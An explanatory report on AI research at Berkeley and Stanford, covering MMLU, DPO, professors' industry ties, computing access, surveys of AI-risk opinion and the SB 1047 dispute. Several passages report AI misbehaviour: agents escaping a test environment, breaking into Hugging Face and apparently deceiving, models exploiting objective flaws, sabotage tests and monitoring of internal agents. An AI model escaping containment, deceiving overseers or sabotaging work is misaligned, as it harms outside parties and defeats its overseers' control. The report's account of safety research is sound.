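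OpenAI's largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9%, while the three smaller versions scored about 25%. Paid online workers without special training scored 34.5%, and the researchers estimated that experts would reach about 89.8%. That estimate was partly an educated guess, because the researchers didn't have human scores for every exam.

The researchers had safety reasons for including law and morality, where GPT-3 did especially badly. They considered good performance on these subjects crucial for aligning future systems with human values. They found that GPT-3's average confidence on a subject could differ from its accuracy by 24 percentage points. The National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy gave Hendrycks fellowships.

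Other researchers soon used MMLU mainly to measure general ability. *UL2* (2022) reported that a new model with 20 billion parameters scored 39.2% on MMLU. The leading models have now reached the original estimate for experts, so the test no longer distinguishes them well. When Amazon (2026) released its Ergo model in December, it compared Ergo with 12 other models on 12 benchmarks, none of which was MMLU.

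Capability research gained more from MMLU than safety research did. Developers got a single score to improve and advertise, but a higher score doesn't show that a model will act on what it knows about law or morality. Safety researchers do use MMLU to check whether a model keeps its general knowledge when their methods are applied, since developers are unlikely to adopt a safety method that makes their model much worse at everything else. *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit for comparing ways to keep models safe during further training, includes MMLU for this purpose.

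### Direct Preference Optimization

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) needs a separate reward model, and is complicated and often unstable. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), Rafailov, Sharma and four colleagues, all at Stanford, showed how to train the language model directly on people's choices.

Their method, usually called DPO, adjusts the model to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

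L = −E[ log σ( β log( π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) ) ]

- x is a prompt, y_w is the reply that a person preferred, and y_l is the reply that the person rejected.
- π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives reply y to prompt x. θ stands for the model's parameters, which training changes.
- π_ref(y | x) is the same probability for the reference model, a fixed copy of the model from before this training.
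- β is a positive number that sets how strongly the method discourages the model from moving away from the reference model.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability.
- E is the average over all the comparisons in the data. The minus sign makes a better fit to people's choices give a smaller loss.

At the start, the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1 and their logarithms are 0. The loss is −log σ(0) = −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred reply and halves that of the rejected one, the expression inside σ becomes log 2 − log ½ = log 4. Then σ(log 4) = 4/5, and the loss falls to −log 0.8, or about 0.22.

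The formula contains no reward model, because Rafailov and colleagues removed it in three steps:

1. RLHF looks for a model that earns a high reward without moving far from the reference model. The best one has a known form: it multiplies the reference probability of each reply by e^(r/β), where r is the reply's reward, and then divides by a number Z that makes the probabilities add up to 1.
2. Solving this for the reward gives r = β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z, where π is the best model. Z is very expensive to calculate, but it depends only on the prompt.
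3. A standard model of human choice says that the probability of preferring one reply depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Both replies answer the same prompt, so Z cancels out.

This leaves the loss above. Training gives the most weight to pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order. The researchers found that the model's writing could break down without this weighting. They tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters, and it did at least as well as RLHF with the standard algorithm PPO at controlling the sentiment of text, summarizing and answering single questions.

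DPO quickly became a standard method. Meta used it to train Llama 3, and both *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) present it as a simpler alternative to RLHF. Developers still use reinforcement learning to train models on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, where a program can score any number of new attempts.

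It's hard to say whether DPO has helped safety or capability more. It lets a small university group run experiments on human preferences that once needed a company's engineers, and it also gives companies a cheaper way to make a product people like. It fits whatever preferences are in the data, including a preference for harmful replies. It also doesn't solve the problem that CHAI researchers found in RLHF, because people who see only part of what a system did will still choose whatever looks good.

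### Professors at companies

Dragan, one of CHAI's founding faculty, is on leave from Berkeley to head AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, according to Underline's *Anca Dragan*. FAR AI's page *Anca Dragan* also lists both posts. In the summary of her 2025 conference talk *What to optimize for*, Dragan recalls deciding in graduate school that what a machine should optimize was a harder question than how. She pursued that question with robots and self-driving cars and now applies it to Google's Gemini models. She also helps write company policy. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced the third version of Google DeepMind's rules for severe risks.

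Abbeel, another CHAI founder, joined Amazon in 2024, when Amazon hired the team from Covariant, the robotics startup he co-founded, and licensed the startup's technology. In December 2025 Amazon's chief executive put him in charge of frontier model research, according to Fortune's *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy announces departure of AI exec Rohit Prasad* (2025). Amazon says his group builds the base model.

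Abbeel's group has since become more important to Amazon. In 2026, the company closed a separate San Francisco lab working on artificial general intelligence but kept his, according to GeekWire. The Decoder's *Amazon reportedly scales back its Nova AI models* says Amazon is moving resources from its older models to his group. The group released Ergo on December 1.

In September 2026 the Center for Human-Compatible AI still listed both professors as faculty and included AI safety among Abbeel's research subjects. Its page did not mention that one of them runs a safety department at Google DeepMind and the other develops Amazon's most advanced models.

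Other professors have founded companies while keeping their university posts:

| Company | Professors among the founders | Business |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI (2022) | Percy Liang and Christopher Ré, Stanford | Computing services for open models |
| Physical Intelligence (2024) | Sergey Levine, Berkeley; Chelsea Finn, Stanford | General-purpose models for robots |
| Virtue AI (2024) | Dawn Song, Berkeley; Sanmi Koyejo and Carlos Guestrin, Stanford | Security testing and protection for AI systems |
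| World Labs (2024) | Fei-Fei Li, Stanford | Models of three-dimensional spaces |

Li was a founding co-director of HAI, and Finn is one of the researchers behind DPO. Liang leads the center that grades AI companies on transparency, and he is also connected to Together AI, which does business with developers and users of open models. That connection doesn't show that the center's scores are biased, but readers should know about it when the center assesses open and closed developers.

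### Who else pays?

Companies also have ties to whole institutes. Members of the BAIR Open Research Commons can have their researchers work with Berkeley faculty and students on projects whose results are open to everyone. Stanford HAI has an affiliate program for companies and offers doctoral students in its data science program mentoring from industry experts as well as faculty. One of HAI's main grant programs is named after Reid Hoffman, a Microsoft director and former OpenAI board member, and his wife, Michelle Yee.

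Open Philanthropy has supported several groups besides CHAI. In 2017 it gave Stanford about $1.3 million over four years for safety research by Liang and three graduate students. In 2018 it gave Berkeley about $1.1 million over three years for work by Levine and Dragan, and in 2021 it gave $330,000 for Song's research on making models harder to fool. These grants are much smaller than CHAI's $17.7 million, but they went to professors who worked mainly in mainstream machine learning. Levine and Song would probably have had large research groups without the grants, so the money may have changed what they studied more than how much research they did.

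### What can a university afford to run?

Even with money for salaries, these groups have far less computing power than large AI companies. CAIS offers outside safety researchers a cluster of 80 A100 processors, a type that NVIDIA introduced in 2020. Stanford's Marlowe cluster has 248 of the newer H100s, which researchers across the university share. Meta used about 31 million hours of H100 time to train its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024. Marlowe would need about 14 years of uninterrupted use to supply that many hours.

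HAI's AI Index put the computing cost of training two 2023 models at $78 million for GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of the most expensive training runs had been growing about 2.4 times a year. At that rate, it would exceed $1 billion by 2027, more than 50 times the total of CHAI's Open Philanthropy grants.

Using a finished model takes far less computing than training one. An A100 or H100 typically has 80 gigabytes of memory, and each parameter of a model usually takes up two bytes. Retraining all the parameters with standard methods takes about 16 bytes for each, because the program also has to store its planned changes. This gives the following minimum numbers of processors:

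| Model size | To run it | To retrain all of it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 billion parameters, as in the DPO study | 1 | 2 |
| 70 billion | 2 | 14 |
| 1.1 trillion, as in Ergo | 28 | 220 |

Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) gives the figure for Ergo's size. At that size, CAIS's cluster could run Ergo but not retrain all of it, while Marlowe would barely have enough memory. Real experiments need more than these minimums. Researchers can reduce the requirements by storing numbers less precisely or retraining only a small part of the model, so a group can still do useful work on a model it couldn't fully retrain.

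Public programs help a little with access to computing. The National Science Foundation began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in 2024, which gives researchers time on government computers and on services donated by companies. The donated services narrow the computing gap but create another tie to the companies. California's 2025 law SB 53 called for a public computing cluster named CalCompute, preferably at the University of California, but made it depend on later funding.

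### When are open models enough?

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. Researchers can read and change its activations and retrain it, so open weights are enough for studying lie detectors or how easily further training removes safeguards. Paid access to the public version is usually enough to measure what a closed model can do, as Song's group did with GPT-5 in CyberGym.

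The size of available models also determines what researchers can study. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) examined how a language model picks an answer to an MMLU question. It used three versions of DeepMind's Chinchilla model, but only the largest, with 70 billion parameters, did well on the test, so the smaller ones were of little use. Outsiders couldn't download Chinchilla, but today a university group can run an open model of that size on two processors.

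Open models are still well behind on long tasks. On Amazon's own test of very long software tasks, Ergo scored 20.5%, the best of any open-weight model tested, while Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 72.6%. A researcher limited to open models can't easily study behavior that appears only when an AI system works successfully for many hours. Customers can download Ergo and run it on their own hardware (Millward, 2026, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*), but they get only the finished model. To find out which stage of training caused a fault, they would also need the training data and earlier versions.

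Some questions therefore need a company's cooperation. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, describe several such projects by Google DeepMind's AGI safety team. The team:

- compared how different parts of Gemini's later training affect its safety;
- tested whether models would commit sabotage, using real situations from their deployment so that the models were less likely to recognize a test;
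- helped put probes that detect misuse into Google's products;
- built monitoring for AI agents that Google uses internally.

Access can also help researchers correct a false alarm. In one case, the team found that ambiguous instructions explained behavior that looked like a model trying to preserve itself. An outsider who had only the model's output might have reported the behavior as evidence of a dangerous goal.

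### Access or independence?

Professors who work for a company or own part of one have reasons not to criticize it. Companies also control what their employees publish, and Shah and Farquhar say that most of their team's work on reducing severe risks is unpublished. If a safety method fails inside Google, university researchers may spend years repeating the mistake.

The strongest reply is that safety research is more useful when researchers can test it on the systems that matter. Shah, who trained at CHAI, and the rest of the team used to avoid Gemini's everyday problems because they took a lot of effort and seemed poor models of future risks. The team now works closely with Gemini's developers. Shah and Farquhar explain that current models are probably similar to those that will soon speed up AI research, so methods that work now have a good chance of working on those models too.

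A critic could see this change as a company's needs taking over a research program. Both explanations may be partly true. The team's success with Gemini can't settle the question, because a method can improve today's product and still fail on a much more capable system. Outside researchers would need to test whether the methods have this weakness, and Google DeepMind gives them some help. Shah and Farquhar's team has advised on more than 70 pieces of outside work in two years and released Gemma Scope 2, a set of tools for studying the company's open Gemma 3 models.

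Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, took a firmer position in an October 2026 article called "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies". Dragan could follow this advice more easily than most, because she still has a professorship at Berkeley.

If many people followed Bengio's advice, universities and nonprofits would gain experienced researchers who could criticize the labs more freely. But those researchers would lose access to unreleased models and internal records, and the labs would have fewer employees willing to object to a risky decision. Laws or contracts could reduce the loss by guaranteeing outsiders access and the right to publish what they find, whereas companies can currently withdraw the help they give university researchers.

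## Does support from tenured professors make concern about AI risk more credible?

Tenured professors make concern about AI risk somewhat more credible, mainly because they have less to gain from it than campaigners or company executives do. Stuart Russell, the best-known example, began warning about AI risk before donors paid for his center. But some professors of similar standing at both universities have other priorities, and the few studies of persuasion haven't shown that a professor's name changes people's minds about AI.

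### Why it matters who is speaking

Most people can't judge whether an advanced AI system would resist being switched off, but they can ask who believes it would and what that person stands to gain. A chief executive who calls their own product dangerous may be advertising how powerful it is, and a campaigner may need donations. A tenured professor who wrote the standard AI textbook has no model to sell, and would lose colleagues' respect if the argument had an obvious flaw.

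An endorsement is evidence only if the professor would be more likely to give it when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5% chance that the danger is serious, and a cautious professor has a 60% chance of endorsing that claim if it is true and a 20% chance if it is false. The professor's endorsement triples the odds from 1:19 to 3:19, raising the reader's estimate to about 14%. If an activist has a 90% chance of endorsing the claim if it is true and an 80% chance if it is false, the activist's endorsement raises the estimate from 5% to only 5.6%.

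If five cautious professors reasoned independently, their support would multiply the odds by 3 five times, to 243 to 19, or 93%. But professors read the same essays, supervise some of the same students and share donors, so five signatures are much weaker evidence than this calculation implies.

People worried about AI were already using professors' standing to make their concern more credible in 2015, when the press was quoting Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates. In *What AI researchers say about risks from AI*, Krakovna (2015) pointed readers to the blogger Scott Alexander's list of worried researchers. Alexander included only the most prestigious, such as full professors at good universities with many highly cited papers.

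### Stuart Russell's warnings

Russell and Peter Norvig published *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* in 1995. More than 1,500 universities in 135 countries have used it, which means many people who build AI learned the subject from a textbook Russell co-wrote. The first edition had a short section on what might happen if the field succeeded.

Russell made the argument at more length in a 2014 essay, *Of Myths and Moonshine*. The physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine" in 1933, and within a day Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell used this example to show that experts can be wrong about what is impossible. He argued that the danger comes from machines that make very good decisions in pursuit of a badly chosen goal, whether or not they become conscious.

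Since then Russell has put his name to a series of public documents that generally ask for more:

| Date | Document | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Open letter from the Future of Life Institute | More research on making AI reliable and beneficial |
| March 2023 | "Pause" letter from the same institute | A halt of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 |
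| May 2023 | Statement organized by CAIS | Treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority |
| May 2024 | *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, in the journal Science | Government oversight, and a third of AI research budgets for safety |
| October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | A ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it |

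Almost any AI researcher could have signed the 2015 letter without embarrassment, but calling for a ban is much riskier for a professor's reputation and puts Russell in conflict with companies that hire CHAI's graduates. Even the milder warnings could attract ridicule at first. In 2015 Andrew Ng, who taught at Stanford and worked for the Chinese company Baidu, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

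Russell has also made the case to the public and to governments. He gave the BBC's Reith Lectures in 2021, four radio talks that covered loss of control, weapons, and the economy. In July 2023 he testified to a US Senate subcommittee alongside Yoshua Bengio and Anthropic's Dario Amodei. He proposed a regulator, licenses for developers, and a mandatory off switch for systems that break into other computers or copy themselves.

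Russell is the founding president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Its second annual conference, in Paris, drew more than 800 researchers from 65 countries, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm* (2026). In June 2026 he warned that humanity was losing control of AI, according to the German report *KI-Experte Russell warnt vor Auslöschung der Menschheit* (2026).

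### How many colleagues have joined in?

Open letters are a poor way to count the professors who are concerned about AI risk. Anyone could sign the pause letter online, and the organizers had to remove false names. Russell and Dawn Song of Berkeley and Martin Hellman, a retired Stanford cryptographer, signed the 2023 extinction statement, but a few prominent names don't show how common the view is on either campus.

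The Science article has 25 authors. Five were Berkeley professors (Russell, Song, Pieter Abbeel, Trevor Darrell and Anca Dragan), about a tenth of BAIR's faculty, and none was at Stanford. But the organizers chose whom to invite, so professors who aren't listed may not have been asked.

Three of the five also helped found CHAI, so the five opinions are less independent than they appear. Dragan, Abbeel and Song all had company ties by the end of 2024, so not all of the five are as distant from industry as Russell.

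### Professors with other priorities

Michael I. Jordan, a Berkeley statistician and computer scientist, has long argued that the public debate about AI focuses on the wrong thing. His essay *Artificial Intelligence: The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet*, first published in 2018, starts with an ultrasound during his wife's pregnancy that showed white spots around the baby's heart. A geneticist put the risk of Down syndrome at 1 in 20. The test that could settle the question had about a 1 in 300 chance of killing the fetus.

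Jordan found that the statistics came from a British study with a lower-resolution machine. The newer machine was probably showing harmless noise as white spots. When he told the geneticist, she said diagnoses had risen when the new machine arrived. The couple declined the test and had a healthy daughter. Jordan concluded that many other families must have faced the same error, and that society needs an engineering discipline for systems that combine data, computers and people. He also thought machines with humanlike intelligence were very far away.

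The ultrasound example is a strong argument for working on ordinary failures, but it is no reason to think that loss of control can't happen. Jordan's estimate of when such machines would arrive also predates ChatGPT.

Alison Gopnik, a Berkeley psychologist who studies how children learn, questions whether a language model is the kind of thing that could want to take over. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, a 2025 article in Science, she and three colleagues from other universities compare such models to writing, printing, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information that others have gathered. On this view, the important questions are who gains and who loses power because of the technology, and social scientists should help answer them.

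If Gopnik is right, Russell's picture of a machine pursuing a goal doesn't describe a chatbot well. It better describes the same model once developers train it to carry out long tasks by itself. Markets and bureaucracies can do great damage without wanting anything, so Gopnik's comparison is compatible with catastrophe, though of a different kind.

Benjamin Recht, who works on machine learning and control at Berkeley, is concerned about how little researchers understand their own methods. In a 2017 talk they wrote together, Recht and Ali Rahimi of Google compared machine learning to alchemy, which also produced useful things without a sound theory. They were uneasy about building health care and public debate on such methods, a worry that doesn't require any belief about superintelligence.

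Stanford's Fei-Fei Li argued in the Financial Times in February 2025 that AI policy should rest on science rather than science fiction. She wanted governments to deal with AI as it is and to protect open-source developers and universities. A month later, a draft report she co-led for California's governor advised lawmakers to consider harms that nobody had yet observed. Li seems to object to basing policy on dramatic scenarios, but not to preparing for future risks.

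Jordan, Gopnik and Li have tenure and reputations as strong as Russell's, so an outsider who counts Russell's standing in favor of the argument has to count theirs as well. But their expertise is relevant in different ways. Jordan knows how data mislead people and Gopnik knows how minds develop, while Russell has spent his career on machines that choose actions to achieve goals, and the argument about losing control starts with such machines.

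### Has opinion at Stanford moved?

In September 2026, Stanford's HAI held a panel on whether AI can slow down, with physicist Surya Ganguli (not Anthropic's Ganguli), computer scientist Diyi Yang and political scientist Rob Reich. According to Stanford HAI's *Can AI Be Slowed Down?*, the discussion opened with a recent incident in which OpenAI's agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

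Yang said researchers already knew that models exploit flaws in their objectives, but the scale was new to her, with hundreds of agents working together over a long period. Ganguli considers groups of interacting models a different scientific problem from a single chatbot, because new kinds of behavior can emerge from the group. He suggested that researchers might need a new physics of agents. Reich was most worried by what looked like deliberate deception, and said there was "genuine cause for concern."

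The panelists recommended independent testing, more openness, systems designed for safety from the start, public oversight and more money for studying how AI behaves. They also recognized that competition between companies, and between the United States and China, makes a slowdown difficult. None of these recommendations is as drastic as the ban Russell supports.

The panel shows that professors at Stanford's largest AI institute now discuss loss of control as a practical problem. It is weaker evidence that anyone has changed their mind, because Reich had spoken at SERI's symposium on existential risk five months earlier and three panelists can't represent HAI's whole faculty. The panelists also based their concern on the incident and on outside investigators' reports about it, which would be evidence no matter who presented them.

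### What do AI researchers think?

Surveys avoid some of the problems of open letters, because they include people who would never sign one. The largest was Grace, Stewart and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), for which 2,778 researchers who had published in leading journals or at leading conferences answered questions in 2023. Different groups gave probabilities for three versions of the question about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment":

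| Event | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| People's inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high figures. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more probable, yet its median is twice as high. The wording evidently affects the answers, so 5% and 10% shouldn't be treated as measurements of the danger.

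Grace and colleagues also gave researchers a summary of Russell's argument from *Of Myths and Moonshine* that a machine will give people exactly what they ask for rather than what they want. Of those who responded, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% considered it harder than other problems in AI. But they generally did not think it more valuable to work on today, so Russell and his allies haven't persuaded most researchers to prioritize it.

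Headlines reported the survey as finding a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* presented critics' objections. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underrate the survey's methods because of misunderstandings, and that her team's brief descriptions may have contributed to these.

More recent surveys also find widespread concern. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They judged that 18 of the risks each had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if developers and governments carry on as usual. But a catastrophe could mean a financial loss of $100 billion, which is far less severe than extinction.

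In the 2023 survey, 35% of respondents said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% said faster progress would. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that by November 2026 more than half of the researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. The two surveys asked different questions, so the size of the change is uncertain.

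### Does a professor's name persuade anyone?

The study closest to a direct test used Russell's own words. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and gave each a passage chosen at random:

- an excerpt from Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine*;
- an older warning about several technologies by the computer scientist Bill Joy;
- a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher;
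- a WIRED article about AI misuse that didn't mention extinction, for comparison.

Participants rated nine statements before and after reading, such as that people can always turn off an AI system that behaves badly. They found Russell's passage the most convincing, but the changes in their beliefs were too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people, about 22 per passage, reached the last part of the survey, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also couldn't separate Russell's reputation from his argument, because nobody read the same text under another name.

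Many participants knew little about the subject. About 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that machines with very different goals would all have reasons to protect themselves and gain resources. Those who knew the safety literature better were generally more concerned. Field suggests that unfamiliarity may explain some of the skepticism, but it is also plausible that people who were already worried read more about AI safety.

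Long conversations seem to do more than short readings. Vael Gates, then a postdoc at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers in early 2022. Shermohammed and Gates (2023) report in *Draft quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI* that five or six months later, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. These results are self-reported, and there was no comparison group. Still, Gates was neither a professor nor an AI researcher, so influencing researchers doesn't require a famous name.

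Skeptical interviewees often said that developers would catch problems by testing their systems before release, or would choose goals that didn't create the danger. Some who didn't want to work on alignment said they would need to see examples in existing systems. An incident like the one at Hugging Face addresses that need more directly than another professor's signature would.

The author's standing within machine learning may matter more than general fame. In Gates and Burns's *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling*, 28 researchers rated several introductions to AI safety. They preferred blog posts by Steinhardt, then a young Berkeley professor, to material by Russell. Several wanted to hear from AI researchers and disliked philosophical or speculative writing. But Steinhardt's posts hardly mention extinction, so readers may have found them easier to agree with. A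 commenter proposed showing people the same articles with the authors' names swapped. That would be a much better test, but Gates doubted they would have the time or money.

Members of the public may be easier to persuade. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compared the answers of 89 people before and after an event at Harvard. Newcomers to the subject raised their estimates of the risk, while people who considered themselves experts did not. But the audience was unusual. Before the event, its average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5%, about three times the average among AI researchers in 2023.

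Better experiments exist on other scientific disputes. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (van Stekelenburg et al., 2022) combined 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. Telling people that scientists agreed had a moderate effect on how much agreement they perceived (0.55 standard deviations) and a small effect on what they believed (0.12). AI researchers disagree far more than climate scientists do, so an honest message about their opinions would probably have even less effect.

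Industry insiders may now be more influential than professors. In September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher warned of human extinction, Paul Christiano said there was a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Christiano trained at Berkeley but is better known for his work at OpenAI and ARC. In a poll that month, about two-thirds of Americans saw a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) linked the poll to warnings from industry figures, but the poll can't show that those warnings caused the concern.

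Professors' influence on lawmakers is just as hard to trace. Two months after Russell's testimony, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who had led the hearing, proposed an independent oversight body that would license developers of advanced AI. Their proposal was close to Russell's advice, but OpenAI's Sam Altman had already asked the same subcommittee for licensing in May. Surveys also reach governments through the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which cites both Field's study and the 2023 survey of researchers.

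### Selected names, textbook fame and donors' money

A list of names can make a minority look like a consensus. Alexander's list included only researchers who had made several strong statements about extreme risk or the near arrival of superhuman AI. If there were 5,000 AI professors and only 2% were worried, an organizer could still collect 100 impressive names. Such a list does prove that some respected people hold the view, which was useful in 2015, when many thought none did.

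Surveys partly address this objection, because in 2023 a majority of surveyed researchers gave extinction or a similar disaster at least a 5% chance. But people also choose whether to answer surveys. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed took part, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the same fellowship as Field.

Someone can also know how AI works without knowing what it will do. In the 2023 survey, respondents gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task within 17 years when asked one way, and within 34 years when asked another. By contrast, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group of mostly junior AI professionals whose median forecasts for tests of AI research skills were largely accurate. Seniority doesn't seem necessary for good short-term forecasts, but skill at predicting test scores a year ahead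 may be a poor guide to who can predict a catastrophe.

Russell's defenders can reply that he is most useful for judging the argument itself. As a textbook author, he should notice if the case for machines resisting shutdown misrepresents how goal-directed programs work. He can say that the reasoning is sound without knowing when such machines will arrive or how likely their builders are to make the mistake.

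The objection about money is the hardest to settle, because CHAI has relied heavily on Open Philanthropy. But the timing counts against the idea that Russell changed his views for money. His textbook raised the question in 1995, and *Of Myths and Moonshine* appeared in 2014, two years before the first CHAI grant.

Donors can still distort the debate without changing anyone's opinion. Open Philanthropy chose Russell partly because he already shared its concerns, and its grants funded his staff, students and events. A professor who thought the danger was exaggerated could not have expected the same support. Dissenters can have interests too. Li, for example, co-founded an AI company.

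## Why did professors at both universities split over California's SB 1047?

Professors split over SB 1047 mainly because they weighed two dangers differently. Supporters feared a catastrophe caused by an advanced AI system, while opponents feared that the bill would stop companies from publishing the models that university researchers depend on. At Berkeley, Russell supported the bill, but three prominent computer scientists asked the governor to veto it. At Stanford, the best-known professors to speak out opposed it.

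### How the bill changed

State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024. Legislators amended it several times before it reached the governor, so an objection to the spring version may not apply to the final one.

The March version of the bill defined a "covered model" as any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or any likely to perform about as well. Before training one, a developer had to decide whether it could "reasonably exclude" a hazardous capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. If it could, the bill required it to certify this under penalty of perjury to a new state body, the Frontier Model Division. Otherwise, the developer had to guard the model against theft, write a safety plan, follow official guidance and be able to shut the model down, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's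 *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024).

The table compares the bill's spring wording with the June version and the text that passed in August. The spring wording includes the April 16 text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), and the June version is in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024).

| | March–April | June | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
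| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Over 10^26 operations costing over $100 million | The same as in June |
| Modified versions that count as new covered models | No separate test | Fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations | The same, if the fine-tuning costs over $10 million |
| Standard for developers | Reasonably exclude hazardous capabilities, or adopt safeguards | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" to avoid unreasonable risk |
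| Shutdown | All copies and derivatives in "a person's" possession or control | The model, and derivatives the developer controls | Only what the developer controls |
| Recipient of safety plans | Frontier Model Division | Frontier Model Division | Attorney general |
| Outside audits | No fixed date | From 2028 | Every year from 2026 |

Wiener made the last big changes to the bill on August 15, partly to meet objections from Anthropic. The Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024) reported that the changes removed the perjury penalty and the Frontier Model Division and changed the legal standard. The Assembly passed the bill 49 to 15 on August 28, and the Senate gave final approval the next day.

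The California Legislature's final *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) counted mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon as a "critical harm". It also counted mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from serious crimes that a model committed with little human oversight. The definition included other harms of comparable gravity but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

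Under the bill, before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it, be able to shut it down and publish a safety plan, with trade secrets removed. The plan had to describe tests for critical harms, including harms that might result from modifying the model. The developer then had to test the model before release and could not release it if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable. The developer had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general.

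No state official had to approve a model in advance. The attorney general could sue over violations. If a violation caused injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty was up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or up to 30% for later violations. A court could also award damages.

### Who took which side

Most of the academic statements came out before the August 15 amendments. Only the September statements could take the final text into account.

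| Date in 2024 | Who | Position | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 6 | Fei-Fei Li, Stanford | Against | Before the August amendments |
| August 7 | Russell, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Lawrence Lessig | For | Before the August amendments |
| Early August | Researchers at seven University of California campuses, Stanford and the University of Southern California | Against | Before the August amendments |
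| August 28 | CAIS and its Action Fund | For | Text that the Assembly passed |
| September | Mark Lemley, Stanford | Against | Final |
| September | Ion Stoica, Joseph Gonzalez and Matei Zaharia, Berkeley; Surya Ganguli, Stanford | Against | Final |

*Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill the "bare minimum for effective regulation". The professors pointed out that companies would assess their own risks and would not be automatically liable for a catastrophe. They compared AI with aircraft and medicines, which industry and government together made safe. They could not say exactly when the risks would arrive, but thought some could appear within years. They considered voluntary promises inadequate because companies had strong incentives to break them.

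CAIS was more closely involved in the bill than any professor, as its political arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, was one of three official sponsors. When the Assembly passed the bill, Dan Hendrycks of CAIS called it a landmark for AI safety, and the fund's Nathan Calvin said it reflected months of work with industry, academics and open-source developers (Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*).

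Li (2024) opposed the bill in an op-ed for Fortune. Her main objections were that developers would be liable for misuse they could not foresee, that a mandatory "kill switch" would deter people from building on open models, that students and academics would lose access to models they needed, and that the bill ignored harms such as bias and deepfakes. She still wanted some kind of legislation and offered to help Wiener write it.

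Academic researchers made a similar case about open models in their joint statement and added that forecasts of AI risk were unscientific. CalChamber, the California Chamber of Commerce's news service, describes the signers from the University of California as faculty, postdocs and graduate students, but those from Stanford and the University of Southern California as only postdocs and graduate students. The statement is therefore clearer evidence of opposition among Berkeley professors than among Stanford professors.

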